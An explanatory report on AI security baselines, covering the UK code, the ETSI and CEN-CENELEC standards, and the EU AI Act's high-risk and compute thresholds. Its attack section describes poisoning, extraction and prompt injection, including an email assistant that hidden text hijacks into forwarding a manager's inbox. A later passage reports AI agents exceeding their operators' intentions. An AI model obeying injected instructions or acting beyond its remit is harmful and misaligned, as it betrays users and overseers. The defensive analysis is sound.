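# Baseline security requirements for high-risk AI: the work of industry, standards bodies and the UK AI Safety Institute

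## What a security baseline for AI is and who writes one

A security baseline is a minimum set of security requirements for every system within a stated scope. Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and companies have tried to agree on one for AI, especially for systems whose failure could do serious harm. The results range from voluntary guidance to binding law, and they do not all use "high-risk" in the same sense.

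Two parts of the British government led work on the UK's baseline. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote a voluntary Code of Practice on AI security. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, produced the guidelines that preceded the code and worked with DSIT on turning it into a European standard. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023, mainly tests models. People can easily mistake it for the baseline's author, especially since the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, put its staff at more than 100 technical specialists, who independently test the capabilities and risks of the most advanced systems.

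A security baseline is useful because different people can refer to the same one. A buyer can write it into a contract, a supplier can build to it once instead of answering a different questionnaire from every customer, and a regulator can cite it instead of inventing a list. Britain already has a baseline for ordinary IT, a certificate called Cyber Essentials that covers the most common attacks. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, or DCMS (2026), counted 61,430 certificates in the year to 30 June 2026. More than 140 businesses have also signed a government pledge to require the certificate across their supply chains, where buyers ask for it instead of inspecting suppliers' networks.

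NCSC wanted something similar for AI. Its slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, give international alignment on minimum requirements as the first reason for writing a standard. According to the slides, security specialists supported the work because the expectations were clear, and the AI industry supported it because the requirements were proportionate. The two groups could still disagree, because requirements that every firm can afford to meet may be too weak for a system that a capable attacker badly wants to break.

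### Attacks that ordinary security does not cover

Ordinary software security protects code, networks and accounts. An AI model's behaviour comes largely from its training data and inputs, so an attacker can change it by tampering with either, without finding a bug or stealing a password. Two documents define most of these attacks. One is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The other is *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write most of the standards supporting the EU's AI Act. The examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.

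**Data poisoning** is tampering with the data a model learns from to change its behaviour. A spammer might feed a mail filter thousands of junk messages marked as harmless, so the filter learns to let them through. Poisoned data is hard to spot in text from the open web. ETSI expects developers to discover it only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where their public training data came from.

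In **model poisoning**, an attacker tampers with a ready-made component instead. For example, a hospital might download a free image model to adapt to its own scans after someone has altered the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it misreads any scan with a certain mark in the corner.

**Evasion** changes a model's input without changing the model. CEN-CENELEC give the example of adding a small amount of artificial noise to an image, which makes an image-recognition system misclassify it.

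**Model inversion** and **model extraction** are attacks on confidentiality that use the answers a system gives. In model inversion, the attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data, for instance by questioning a model trained on patient records until its answers reveal somebody's diagnosis. In model extraction, the attacker uses the answers to copy the model itself. A competitor might send a credit-scoring service a few hundred thousand invented applicants and train a copy on the scores it returns. ETSI suggests limiting how fast customers can query a model, partly because this slows extraction. An attacker can also get the model by breaking into a server and copying the weights, but that is conventional data theft.

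In **direct prompt injection**, the user is the attacker, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to forget its rules and approve a refund. In **indirect prompt injection**, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read later. Suppose an assistant can read and send a manager's email. A stranger sends the manager a message with invisible text telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox, and the assistant does so the next time the manager asks for a summary. The manager has done nothing unusual, and the malicious text arrived by email just as legitimate messages do.

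The two sets of definitions do not quite match. ETSI limits data poisoning to training datasets, while CEN-CENELEC also include data that a system retrieves or reads while in use, which overlaps with indirect prompt injection. ETSI cites indirect prompt injection as one reason why AI needs its own security requirements, but does not define it. A supplier that has tested for "data poisoning" under one text may therefore not have tested for the same thing under the other.

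A security baseline for AI supplements ordinary security. CEN-CENELEC leave passwords, servers and networks out of their draft because other standards already cover them. They also state that nobody can eliminate every AI-specific risk.

### Security and safety

CEN-CENELEC use the AI Act's definition of cybersecurity for AI, which is resilience against malicious third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Safety is wider and includes harm that a system does when nobody is attacking it. For example, a diagnostic model may miss tumours because its training data was poor, or a software agent may do something its operator never asked for.

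Narayan (2026) described several failures of that last kind in a statement to Parliament on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*. That summer, AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, with significant consequences. The operators had given each agent a task, usually with details of its environment or rules to follow, and left it to work for hours or days, deciding on its own how to proceed. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported incidents of this kind. A baseline that covers only how well a system resists outsiders would not have been designed to prevent such incidents.

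Still, safety and security overlap in several ways. An attack can cause a safety failure, as when poisoned data leads to a wrong diagnosis. Some controls also help with both. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, which limits the damage whether a hidden instruction has hijacked the email assistant or the assistant has malfunctioned on its own. If an agent strays into another company's network, its operator has a safety problem and the other company has a security incident.

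The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October 2026, concerns essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan told Parliament that the government was looking at how the regime could cover both AI-related cyber risk and "loss of control", including the reporting of near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight. At that point ministers were still weighing proposals and had published no clauses for them.

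### From guideline to law

Texts on AI security differ a good deal in force, and the same content can move from a weaker form to a stronger one. The UK's baseline, for example, started as guidelines and became a government code. ETSI then published it as a Technical Specification and, eight months later, as a European Standard.

| Document | Who approves it | What force it has | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
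| Guideline | The body that issues it | Advice | NCSC's guidelines, 2023 |
| Voluntary code | The government or industry group behind it | A commitment for those who choose to adopt it | DSIT's Code of Practice, January 2025 |
| Technical Specification | The committee that drafted it | Contains requirements, but use is voluntary | ETSI's first version, April 2025 |
| European Standard | National standards organisations | Use is voluntary; national bodies adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards | ETSI's second version, December 2025 |
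| Harmonised standard | As above, after a request from the European Commission, which then cites it in the EU's Official Journal | Use is voluntary but brings a legal benefit | The intended status of CEN-CENELEC's draft |
| Law | A legislature | Mandatory | The EU AI Act |

A Technical Specification and a European Standard differ mostly in who has to approve them. According to ETSI's *Understanding standards*, a committee can approve its own Technical Specification, which suits texts needed quickly. A European Standard goes to the national standards organisations for approval. For the AI baseline, that procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and the national organisations then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the result and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The UK takes part although it has left the EU. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, names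 the British Standards Institution as the UK's representative in ETSI approvals.

Even at this level, compliance is voluntary. ETSI quotes the World Trade Organisation's definition of a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not mandatory". A standard can become compulsory when a customer puts it in a contract or a legislator refers to it. Harmonised standards have the closest tie to law. If a company follows one, its product gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may take another route, but then it has to show that its product meets those requirements.

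A voluntary standard can be full of the word "shall" because the word binds only those who claim to conform. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Anyone who claims to conform has to meet every "shall" that applies to them, but can depart from a "should" and still conform. For example, under the ETSI baseline's provisions (its numbered requirements and recommendations) on testing, developers *shall* make sure that every model they release has gone through security testing, and developers and operators *should* use independent testers. A developer that tests its model with its own staff can therefore still conform.

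Not every "shall" is strict. Under ETSI's provisions, developers shall provide security patches "where possible", and operators shall apply controls based on several considerations, including cost. Two firms can meet such a provision with quite different levels of protection. Guides and Technical Reports are weaker still, because ETSI does not allow requirements in them.

### The standards bodies

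A 2012 EU regulation designates ETSI, CEN and CENELEC as the European standardisation organisations (ETSI, *The Standards Ecosystem*, 2023). ETSI developed around telecommunications, including the GSM mobile phone system, and has members and users well beyond Europe. CEN and CENELEC are federations of national bodies from 34 countries, including the UK. A joint committee of the two is drafting the AI Act standards at the European Commission's request.

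The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards for use worldwide. ETSI cites two of them, one for AI vocabulary and one for managing information security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, issues voluntary frameworks. ETSI also cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

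NCSC can advise on what a baseline should contain, but it cannot make anyone follow one. It is not a standards body, and it describes itself in its slides as "not a policy department or a regulator". In Britain, ministers and Parliament decide whether a baseline is mandatory, and the department in charge changed in 2026.

### Which UK department holds cyber policy now

The Code of Practice has most likely moved to DCMS along with DSIT's cyber security team. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and shared out its work. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, the government's fact sheet of that month, AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The cyber security team moved to an enlarged DCMS with its people and funding, as DCMS told its stakeholders in September. Work up to July 2026 was done under DSIT's name.

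The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reported that Burnham had reappointed Liz Lloyd, who had held the cyber brief at DSIT. The Cabinet Office release of 12 October quotes her as Cyber Minister. She holds posts in two departments. Her official page, *Baroness Lloyd of Effra CBE*, lists national and government cyber security in her DCMS portfolio and "tech standards" among her duties at the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A future British position on an AI security standard could plausibly involve both departments.

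DCMS shares responsibility for the subject with the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, who is in charge of the National Cyber Action Plan, the government's strategy for defending the wider economy against hackers. Officials first promised the plan for the end of 2025. By late November 2026, they were aiming for 9 December, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026).

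## 2023 to January 2025: from joint guidelines to the UK Code of Practice

The UK's baseline began as advice in November 2023, when NCSC and its US counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with 21 other agencies and ministries. The 23 bodies came from 18 countries, including Japan, Israel, Nigeria, Chile and Singapore. No Chinese body was among them, although China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a broader statement on AI safety, at a summit in Britain that month. Eleven technology companies contributed to the text, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

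The guidelines cover four stages of an AI system's life. Secure design covers staff training, the choice of model and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). Secure development is mostly about suppliers and record-keeping, so that an organisation knows where its models and data came from. Secure deployment covers protecting servers and model weights, planning for incidents, and testing before release. Secure operation and maintenance covers monitoring, updates and sharing lessons with other organisations.

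NCSC and CISA place most of the responsibility on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and offers it under its own name. They argue that users usually cannot see enough of a system to judge its risks. A provider that cannot remove a risk should therefore tell its users about it and advise them how to use the system securely.

A buyer could not have used the guidelines to pass or fail a supplier. NCSC and CISA call the contents "considerations and mitigations" and describe what a well-run organisation does, addressing it as "you". For example, you release a model only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", such as benchmarking or red teaming (in which testers attack the system as an adversary would). The guidelines don't specify which tests to run, who should run them or what result is good enough. They also have no numbered requirements for a contract to cite.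 This vagueness probably made it easier for 18 countries to agree.

### A voluntary code on its way to a standard

On 15 May 2024, DSIT opened a consultation with *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. DSIT proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code, then submitting the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. It hoped to submit the code by September 2024.

The draft code had 12 principles, several of which kept the guidelines' headings word for word. Under each principle, DSIT wrote numbered provisions, marked them "shall" or "should", and named who had to act. For example, testing before release became provision 9.1, under which developers shall not release a model without a security assessment. An auditor can ask to see the record of that assessment, although the developer chooses the tests.

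In its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), DSIT said it chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free to read, and the process is usually fast. It had also used this route before, for internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras, doorbells and smart speakers. In the call for views, DSIT says the 2018 code for these devices led to the world's first enforceable security requirements for consumer technology.

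ETSI turned the 2018 code into a Technical Specification in 2019 and into a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and the security requirements took effect on 29 April 2024, about five and a half years after the code. Australia then drew on EN 303 645 for its own mandatory rules on smart devices, which took effect on 4 March 2026.

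The device code is an encouraging but partial precedent for AI. The 2018 code had 13 guidelines, and British law made only three of them compulsory. Manufacturers may not ship devices with a shared default password, must publish a way to report vulnerabilities, and must state how long they will provide security updates. Australia's rules cover the same three points. An inspector can check each of these in a few minutes with the device and the manufacturer's website. Much of the AI code concerns work such as threat modelling and risk management, and an inspector would have to judge how well a firm had done it.

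DSIT also rejected several alternatives, at least for now. It said regulation needed more evidence and more international agreement first. It thought industry should lead any certification scheme, and that this too should wait for agreed requirements. DSIT dropped the idea of a form on which AI companies would tell customers how they had secured a product, because of the burden and because companies might become liable for what they wrote. It also decided against guidance for consumers, saying they should not be the first to carry the burden of security.

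### The evidence DSIT commissioned

DSIT commissioned a risk assessment, two literature reviews and a survey. They provide fairly good evidence of what could go wrong with AI systems and how little many businesses had done about it, but much weaker evidence of how often attackers had succeeded.

Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, and Manchester Metropolitan University carried out the risk assessment, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024). They identified 72 earlier risk assessments and 28 publications connected with governments and industry, and mapped vulnerabilities at each stage from design to maintenance. They also collected 23 case studies of attacks (the call for views counts 22). Only a few of the attacks had happened outside a research setting, and they acknowledged that the shortage of real cases limited their conclusions. They interviewed five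 of Grant Thornton's clients, from insurance, banking and media. Some did not know that their organisation used AI, and the rest knew about the risks but had nobody in-house who could assess them.

Queen's University Belfast carried out one of the literature reviews, *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*. It went through about 18,000 publications and closely analysed more than 415, only 28% of which came from industry. For the other review, the AI security company Mindgard looked for advice that governments and companies had already published, and found 45 distinct recommendations in 67 sources. DSIT used Mindgard's review to show which existing publications overlapped with each principle of its code.

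DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) gives the most direct support for a baseline. IFF Research, a polling company, interviewed 350 businesses by telephone for it in January and February 2024. Of these, 239 were already using AI and the others planned to. Among the 239, 47% had no security practices specific to AI and another 13% were unsure. Asked whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% of respondents said no and 33% did not know. Most of these firms did pay attention to security in general, since 90% had at least one arrangement for governing cyber risk. They also tended to buy AI ready-made. A firm that does so depends on its supplier's security and often does not know what to ask for.

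IFF called 10,924 businesses and completed interviews with 3% of them, or 16% of those that gave a definite answer. It deliberately included more large and medium-sized firms than a random sample would have, and did not weight the results to correct for this. DSIT therefore warns that the results do not represent British business as a whole. The call for views reports the 47% without mentioning that the figure excludes firms that had not yet adopted AI.

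### How people responded

The consultation closed on 9 August 2024 with 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 72 organisations that gave a headquarters location, 54% were based in the UK and 26% in North America. Many responses came from trade bodies, so one response could represent many companies. Respondents could skip most questions, so the totals differ in the table below.

| Proposal | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
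|---|---|---|---|---|
| A voluntary code that leads to a global standard | 116 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Including each of the 12 principles | 101–108 | 83–90% | 5–9% | 6–9% |
| The four groups with roles under the code | 109 | 62% | 29% | 8% |
| The code has enough detail to improve security | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| DSIT's analysis of the alternatives | 98 | 64% | 20% | 15% |

The high figures for the principles mostly reflect agreement about which topics the code should cover. DSIT asked whether each principle belonged in the code, and few people would say that a security code should leave out supply chains or monitoring. Many who answered yes also proposed new provisions or different wording. Support was much lower for questions about how the code would work, such as who would do what and whether the text was detailed enough.

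DSIT overstated satisfaction with the level of detail, writing that "a majority" found it sufficient when the figure was 45%. Even among those who answered yes and explained why, the most common request was for more detail. DSIT kept the code short, saying it did not want to be prescriptive, and put the extra detail into a separate implementation guide.

Some respondents thought a voluntary code was too weak and wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory at once. Those who rejected DSIT's analysis of the alternatives often gave this reason. DSIT replied that most respondents had backed its plan and that it would concentrate on the global standard. However, backing the plan did not necessarily mean opposing a law, since some respondents wanted a voluntary code first and a law later.

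Others wanted the code to cover ethics, bias and safety. DSIT refused because those subjects belonged to other teams, including AISI, and it replaced "safety" with "security" in one provision to clarify the scope. NCSC's slides list DSIT, NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, as technical reviewers of the implementation guide, and do not mention AISI.

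### Who is responsible for what

The draft gave duties to developers, system operators and "data controllers", and named end-users as the group the other three should inform and protect. Nearly three in ten respondents disagreed with this scheme. Their most common complaint, which many supporters shared, was that it left out some stakeholders.

The term "data controller" was a problem because it already has a legal meaning in data protection law. A company could have been a controller under the code but not under the law, or vice versa. DSIT consulted the ICO and changed the term to "data custodian", which covers whoever controls permissions for the data or sets the policies for its use. It also removed a provision on data protection impact assessments after respondents objected to including privacy law in a security code.

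DSIT then added a fifth group, "affected entities", because respondents had pointed out that an AI system can affect people and technologies that never use it. The definition oddly covers individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, it excludes someone whose loan application an AI system has rejected, even though that person is an obvious example of what respondents had in mind. This matters little in practice, since the code's main provision for this group is a recommendation that developers and operators support it after a security incident.

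Several duties also moved from one group to another. In the draft, developers should give end-users guidance on secure use, but in the final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), system operators shall do so, and an outside developer shall give operators the information they need. This makes sense for a company that builds a customer service tool on a model it bought, because the model's developer may have no contact with the tool's users. DSIT also added a recommendation that contracts with cloud providers support compliance, and stated that one organisation can hold several roles. For example, a bank that trains its own fraud model and runs it on its own network is both developer and operator.

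These changes make responsibility clearer when each company knows its direct suppliers and customers. They help less when a model passes through many parties, as open models often do.

### Open-source developers

The draft said that developers shall inform end-users of additional model functionality and let them opt out. Respondents told DSIT that this would be difficult in an open-source setting. Someone who publishes a model for anyone to download may have no contract with its users and no way to reach them. The final version gives system operators the narrower duty of telling end-users about updates relevant to security.

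DSIT also widened its definition of a developer to include anyone who adapts a model. A company that trains an open model further on its own data takes on a developer's duties for the resulting model. Operators that use a poorly documented model have to explain why in writing, assess the risk and put controls in place. These changes shifted some of the work to organisations that use open models, which are usually better placed to do it than volunteers who wrote part of the code.

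The code did not exempt open-source developers. According to DSIT, some provisions are "less applicable" to open-source models, and developers should check the implementation guide to find out which requirements apply to them. The code itself does not specify which of its "shall" provisions an open-source project may ignore.

### Overlap with other frameworks

Respondents who rejected DSIT's overall plan often objected that the world did not need another standard. The US and the EU had work under way, and companies had published their own frameworks. Others were confused by the number of British codes. DSIT expected organisations that followed the AI code to follow its software and cyber governance codes as well.

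DSIT replied that it was taking part in other standards bodies and working with the US and European partners to keep requirements aligned. It added references to related publications at the start of most principles and trimmed the provisions on software supply chains to match other frameworks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*, an account of a discussion about the finished code, says the code most needed to fit with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ETSI's work, so that firms would not have to do the same work twice.

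Cross-references help a company that already follows another framework see what it has covered, but they do not reduce the number of documents. DSIT describes the final AI code as an addendum to its software code, so a small company selling an AI product still has at least two texts to read. In a DSIT survey in the winter of 2025–26, some security firms said they were unsure whether the government's codes contained anything new or just summarised existing guidance.

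### Cost to small firms

DSIT asked organisations whether the requirements would have financial or other effects on them. Of the 65 that answered, 62% said yes and 15% said no. It also asked for figures, which very few supplied. Respondents wrote more generally about staff time and capacity, and some doubted they could find people with the right skills.

DSIT accepted that the code would cost firms money, but argued that a successful attack would cost more. It added that firms could use good security to stand out from competitors, that ETSI's standard would be free, and that early adopters of the code would already meet at least part of the standard. The cost comparison is hard to assess without knowing what compliance costs or how likely an attack is, and DSIT had little data on either. Even if security saves the economy money overall, a small firm may not be able to afford it this year.

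The changes to the text probably helped small firms more than the arguments did. The draft required organisations to review their training on AI security at least every six months, and the final code replaced this with "regularly". DSIT removed a recommendation for red teaming after respondents called the testing provisions too prescriptive and noted the lack of an agreed international framework for such exercises. It also changed the ability to restore a system to a known good state from a requirement to a recommendation. Each change makes the code cheaper to follow but lowers the level of security it guarantees.

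Other changes made the Code stricter. Developers now have to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, whereas the draft had only recommended that they record such hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which lets a recipient check that nobody has altered the file. DSIT also added a requirement for "proportionate protections" where training data or model weights could be confidential.

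The main help for small firms was the implementation guide. DSIT commissioned it from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos who co-leads a widely used list of the top ten security risks in language model applications. DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed each draft, according to the government's page for the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). The guide sets out steps that an organisation could take to meet each provision and links them to examples of AI in use, according to NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. A small firm can look up a case like its own instead of having to interpret a provision's general wording, though it still needs somebody to carry out the steps.

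*Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), which the research firm Pye Tait produced for DSIT, later provided better evidence on price. Pye Tait surveyed 50 companies that sell AI security services, and 48 of them estimated what a typical customer pays each year. They described 236 services, of which 35% were free and 37% cost £50,000 or more. Pye Tait concluded that cost is "less likely to be a significant barrier" for smaller organisations.

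That conclusion seems too strong. The survey covered sellers, who have an interest in describing their prices as manageable, but no small AI developers. The free services may not do the same job as the expensive ones, so the average price is of little use to a firm that needs an expensive one. The prices also exclude the time of a firm's own staff, which respondents had worried about in 2024. Neither the consultation nor the market study established what it costs a ten-person company to follow the code.

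In its market research, DSIT identified 66 AI security providers in Britain in 2025 and 111 the following year, which suggests that expertise has become easier to find.

### The Code of 31 January 2025

DSIT published the final code, the implementation guide and its response to the consultation together on 31 January 2025. One of the code's 13 principles is new and covers the end of a system's life, which the 2023 guidelines had mentioned only briefly. Respondents had asked for it, and the OECD's definition of the AI life cycle can also include this stage. Developers and operators that transfer a model or its training data to another organisation, or retire a system, have to involve the data custodians and dispose of the material securely. For instance, a hospital that replaces a diagnostic model should not leave the old one on a server where an attacker could query it for information about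 former patients. Pye Tait found that 27% of security companies had no service for this principle, a larger share than for any other.

The code applies to all kinds of AI systems and sets no higher tier of requirements for dangerous uses. It leaves out academics who build systems purely for research and do not deploy them. Companies that only resell models are also unlikely to be in scope. The government said at the time that it would use separate, binding legislation to deal with the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

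The code is voluntary, and DSIT did not set up a certificate like Cyber Essentials for organisations that adopt it, so it is difficult to say how many developers follow it. Among the sellers of AI security services in Pye Tait's survey, 92% had heard of the code and half used it when creating or selling their services, but only 16% referred to it when dealing with clients. About half said that legislation would encourage them to offer more.

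In January 2025 DSIT promised to update the code and the guide to mirror ETSI's eventual standard. In January 2026, after ETSI had published the European Standard, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), a notice from the British technology trade association techUK, said the update would come "soon". In July 2026 DSIT was still saying "shortly". The September newsletter from DCMS, which had taken over the cyber security team, lists no new version, and none seems to have appeared by early December. By then DSIT had already begun encouraging companies to adopt the ETSI standard itself, so a firm starting now would do better to work from that text than from the code.

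## 2024: three ways of deciding which AI is high-risk

The UK code sets the same security requirements for a spam filter as for a system that ranks job applicants. While DSIT was consulting on the draft in 2024, governments and companies were developing two ways to identify AI that needs stricter treatment. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August, puts heavy requirements on systems with certain uses. At a summit in Seoul in May, AI companies promised extra precautions for models with certain capabilities, and the AI Act also sets a threshold for such models.

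Three invented products help to compare the approaches. A software firm in Leeds pays for access to a language model and builds a CV-ranking tool on it. The tool scores each applicant's CV against the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list, which the recruiter is free to ignore. An online shop runs a customer-service chatbot, also built on a model it pays to use, that answers questions about orders. An AI company offers a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

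### The EU's list of uses

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two routes to high-risk status. One is for products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, that are already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending law that narrowed this route in July 2026. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that learns which floors are busy and sends lifts there in advance would probably not count as a safety component, but software that decides when the doors can safely close probably would.

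The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit and public benefits), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the listed uses count, and the Commission must follow a formal procedure to add one. A national authority cannot classify an unlisted system as high-risk just because it looks dangerous.

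The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both routes with many worked examples. The Act had given the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines, but the draft came out on 19 May and was open for comment until 23 July. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, but does not seem to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Still, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard sees the draft as a strong sign of how the Commission will apply the rules.

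High-risk systems must meet requirements that include cybersecurity, under Article 15. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Exemptions for minor tasks

Some systems with a listed use have little influence on the final decision, so a provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural task (such as spotting duplicate applications), improves finished human work, checks past human decisions for unusual patterns, or does preparatory work such as indexing files. The provider cannot claim an exemption for a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

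The provider makes this judgement itself. It has to write down its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. National authorities can check the classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The CV-ranking tool is high-risk. Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, and the European Commission gives almost exactly this tool as an example. It doesn't matter that the recruiter can ignore the ranking, because the scores are still a main input to the decision. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so a provider cannot use it to escape the category. The tool also evaluates applicants from their personal data, which almost certainly counts as profiling and rules out an exemption.

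A small change in function can change whether a tool is high-risk. The employment examples in the Commission's draft guidelines exempt tools that organise CVs in a searchable database, check a lawyer's bar membership or schedule interviews. A tool that writes job descriptions is also exempt if a recruiter lists the qualifications, but high-risk if it chooses them itself. These distinctions make sense for preventing unfair hiring but less sense for security, because the exempt database holds the same CVs as a tool that ranks candidates and is just as attractive to a thief.

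Customer service is not on the list, so the shop's chatbot is not high-risk. Under the rules in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, its provider must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form.

RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, classified its own chatbot under the AI Act in *AI Act Chatbot*. The chatbot answers questions about the Act by looking up relevant documents and passing them to Mistral Small 3, a language model. RTR concluded that it had transparency duties but none of the duties for high-risk systems. It also found that it was not the provider of a general-purpose model, because it used Mistral's model unchanged. A bank's chatbot that assessed customers' creditworthiness would be high-risk, because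 that use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The frontier model is harder to classify. Article 6 classifies AI systems, and a model becomes part of a system when somebody builds a product on it. The Leeds firm's tool is therefore high-risk, but the model behind it is not. Many AI companies also sell a finished assistant, though, and then its *intended purpose* matters, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

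Under the Commission's draft, an AI assistant is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant shortlisting job applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many providers mention recruitment and public-sector decisions in their marketing. If the final guidelines keep this wording, some of the best-known AI products could be high-risk unless their providers change how they market them.

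### Use and access

Classifying AI by use has several advantages. The same language model can suggest recipes or help decide who gets a job interview, and a mistake in hiring can deprive someone of a livelihood. A provider can usually classify its product before selling it, and a buyer can check the classification against a published list. Providers of most systems have no compliance costs.

Security risk, though, also depends heavily on what a system can access. Suppose the shop lets its chatbot open customer accounts and issue refunds, while the CV tool can only read CVs and return a list. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV might move up the ranking unfairly. Someone who hijacks the chatbot could steal thousands of customers' details and a lot of money. The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems covers the CV tool but not the chatbot.

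Under recital 55 of the Act, critical infrastructure components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. AI software that monitors a water company's network for intruders is therefore not high-risk on that ground, even though an attacker might well start by disabling it.

The Commission's draft treats AI components that work together, including agents, as one system, so a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing a recruitment tool into harmless-looking parts. But the combined system is high-risk only if it has a listed purpose, so access to a company's email, payments and source code does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

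In fairness to the AI Act, it was arguably never meant to be a complete security law, and other rules cover a shop's customer data. This is a reason not to use its high-risk list as the only guide to which AI systems need securing.

### Capability thresholds

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published. The signatories included Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Seoul Summit*), and more companies had joined by February 2025.

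Each company agreed to publish a safety framework setting the threshold at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" without safeguards. If safeguards could not keep the risk below that threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

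The commitments let each signatory choose its own thresholds and how to test for them. One company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs much stronger protection against theft. Another might set that threshold higher or test for it differently, so two similar models can end up with quite different security. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records, but they did not set any there.

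The EU set a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk, and the Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has *systemic risk* if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (ten trillion trillion). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

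A common rule of thumb gives an idea of the size of such a model. Training takes about six calculations per model weight for every token of training text, where a token is a word or part of one. For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the total is:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

That is just under the threshold. Another two trillion tokens would put the model over it, though its capabilities might barely change.

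Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The company with the frontier model would very likely have these duties, but the Leeds firm and the shop would not, as long as they used their suppliers' models unchanged.

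### Whether compute is a good measure

The risk of theft is probably the best reason to base security requirements on a model's capabilities. Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights can train away its safeguards and use it for any purpose, regardless of the purpose its developer intended. The developer also has to decide how to protect the weights during training, before it has any customers. A list of uses is not much help at that stage, but the developer can estimate in advance how much computation the training will take.

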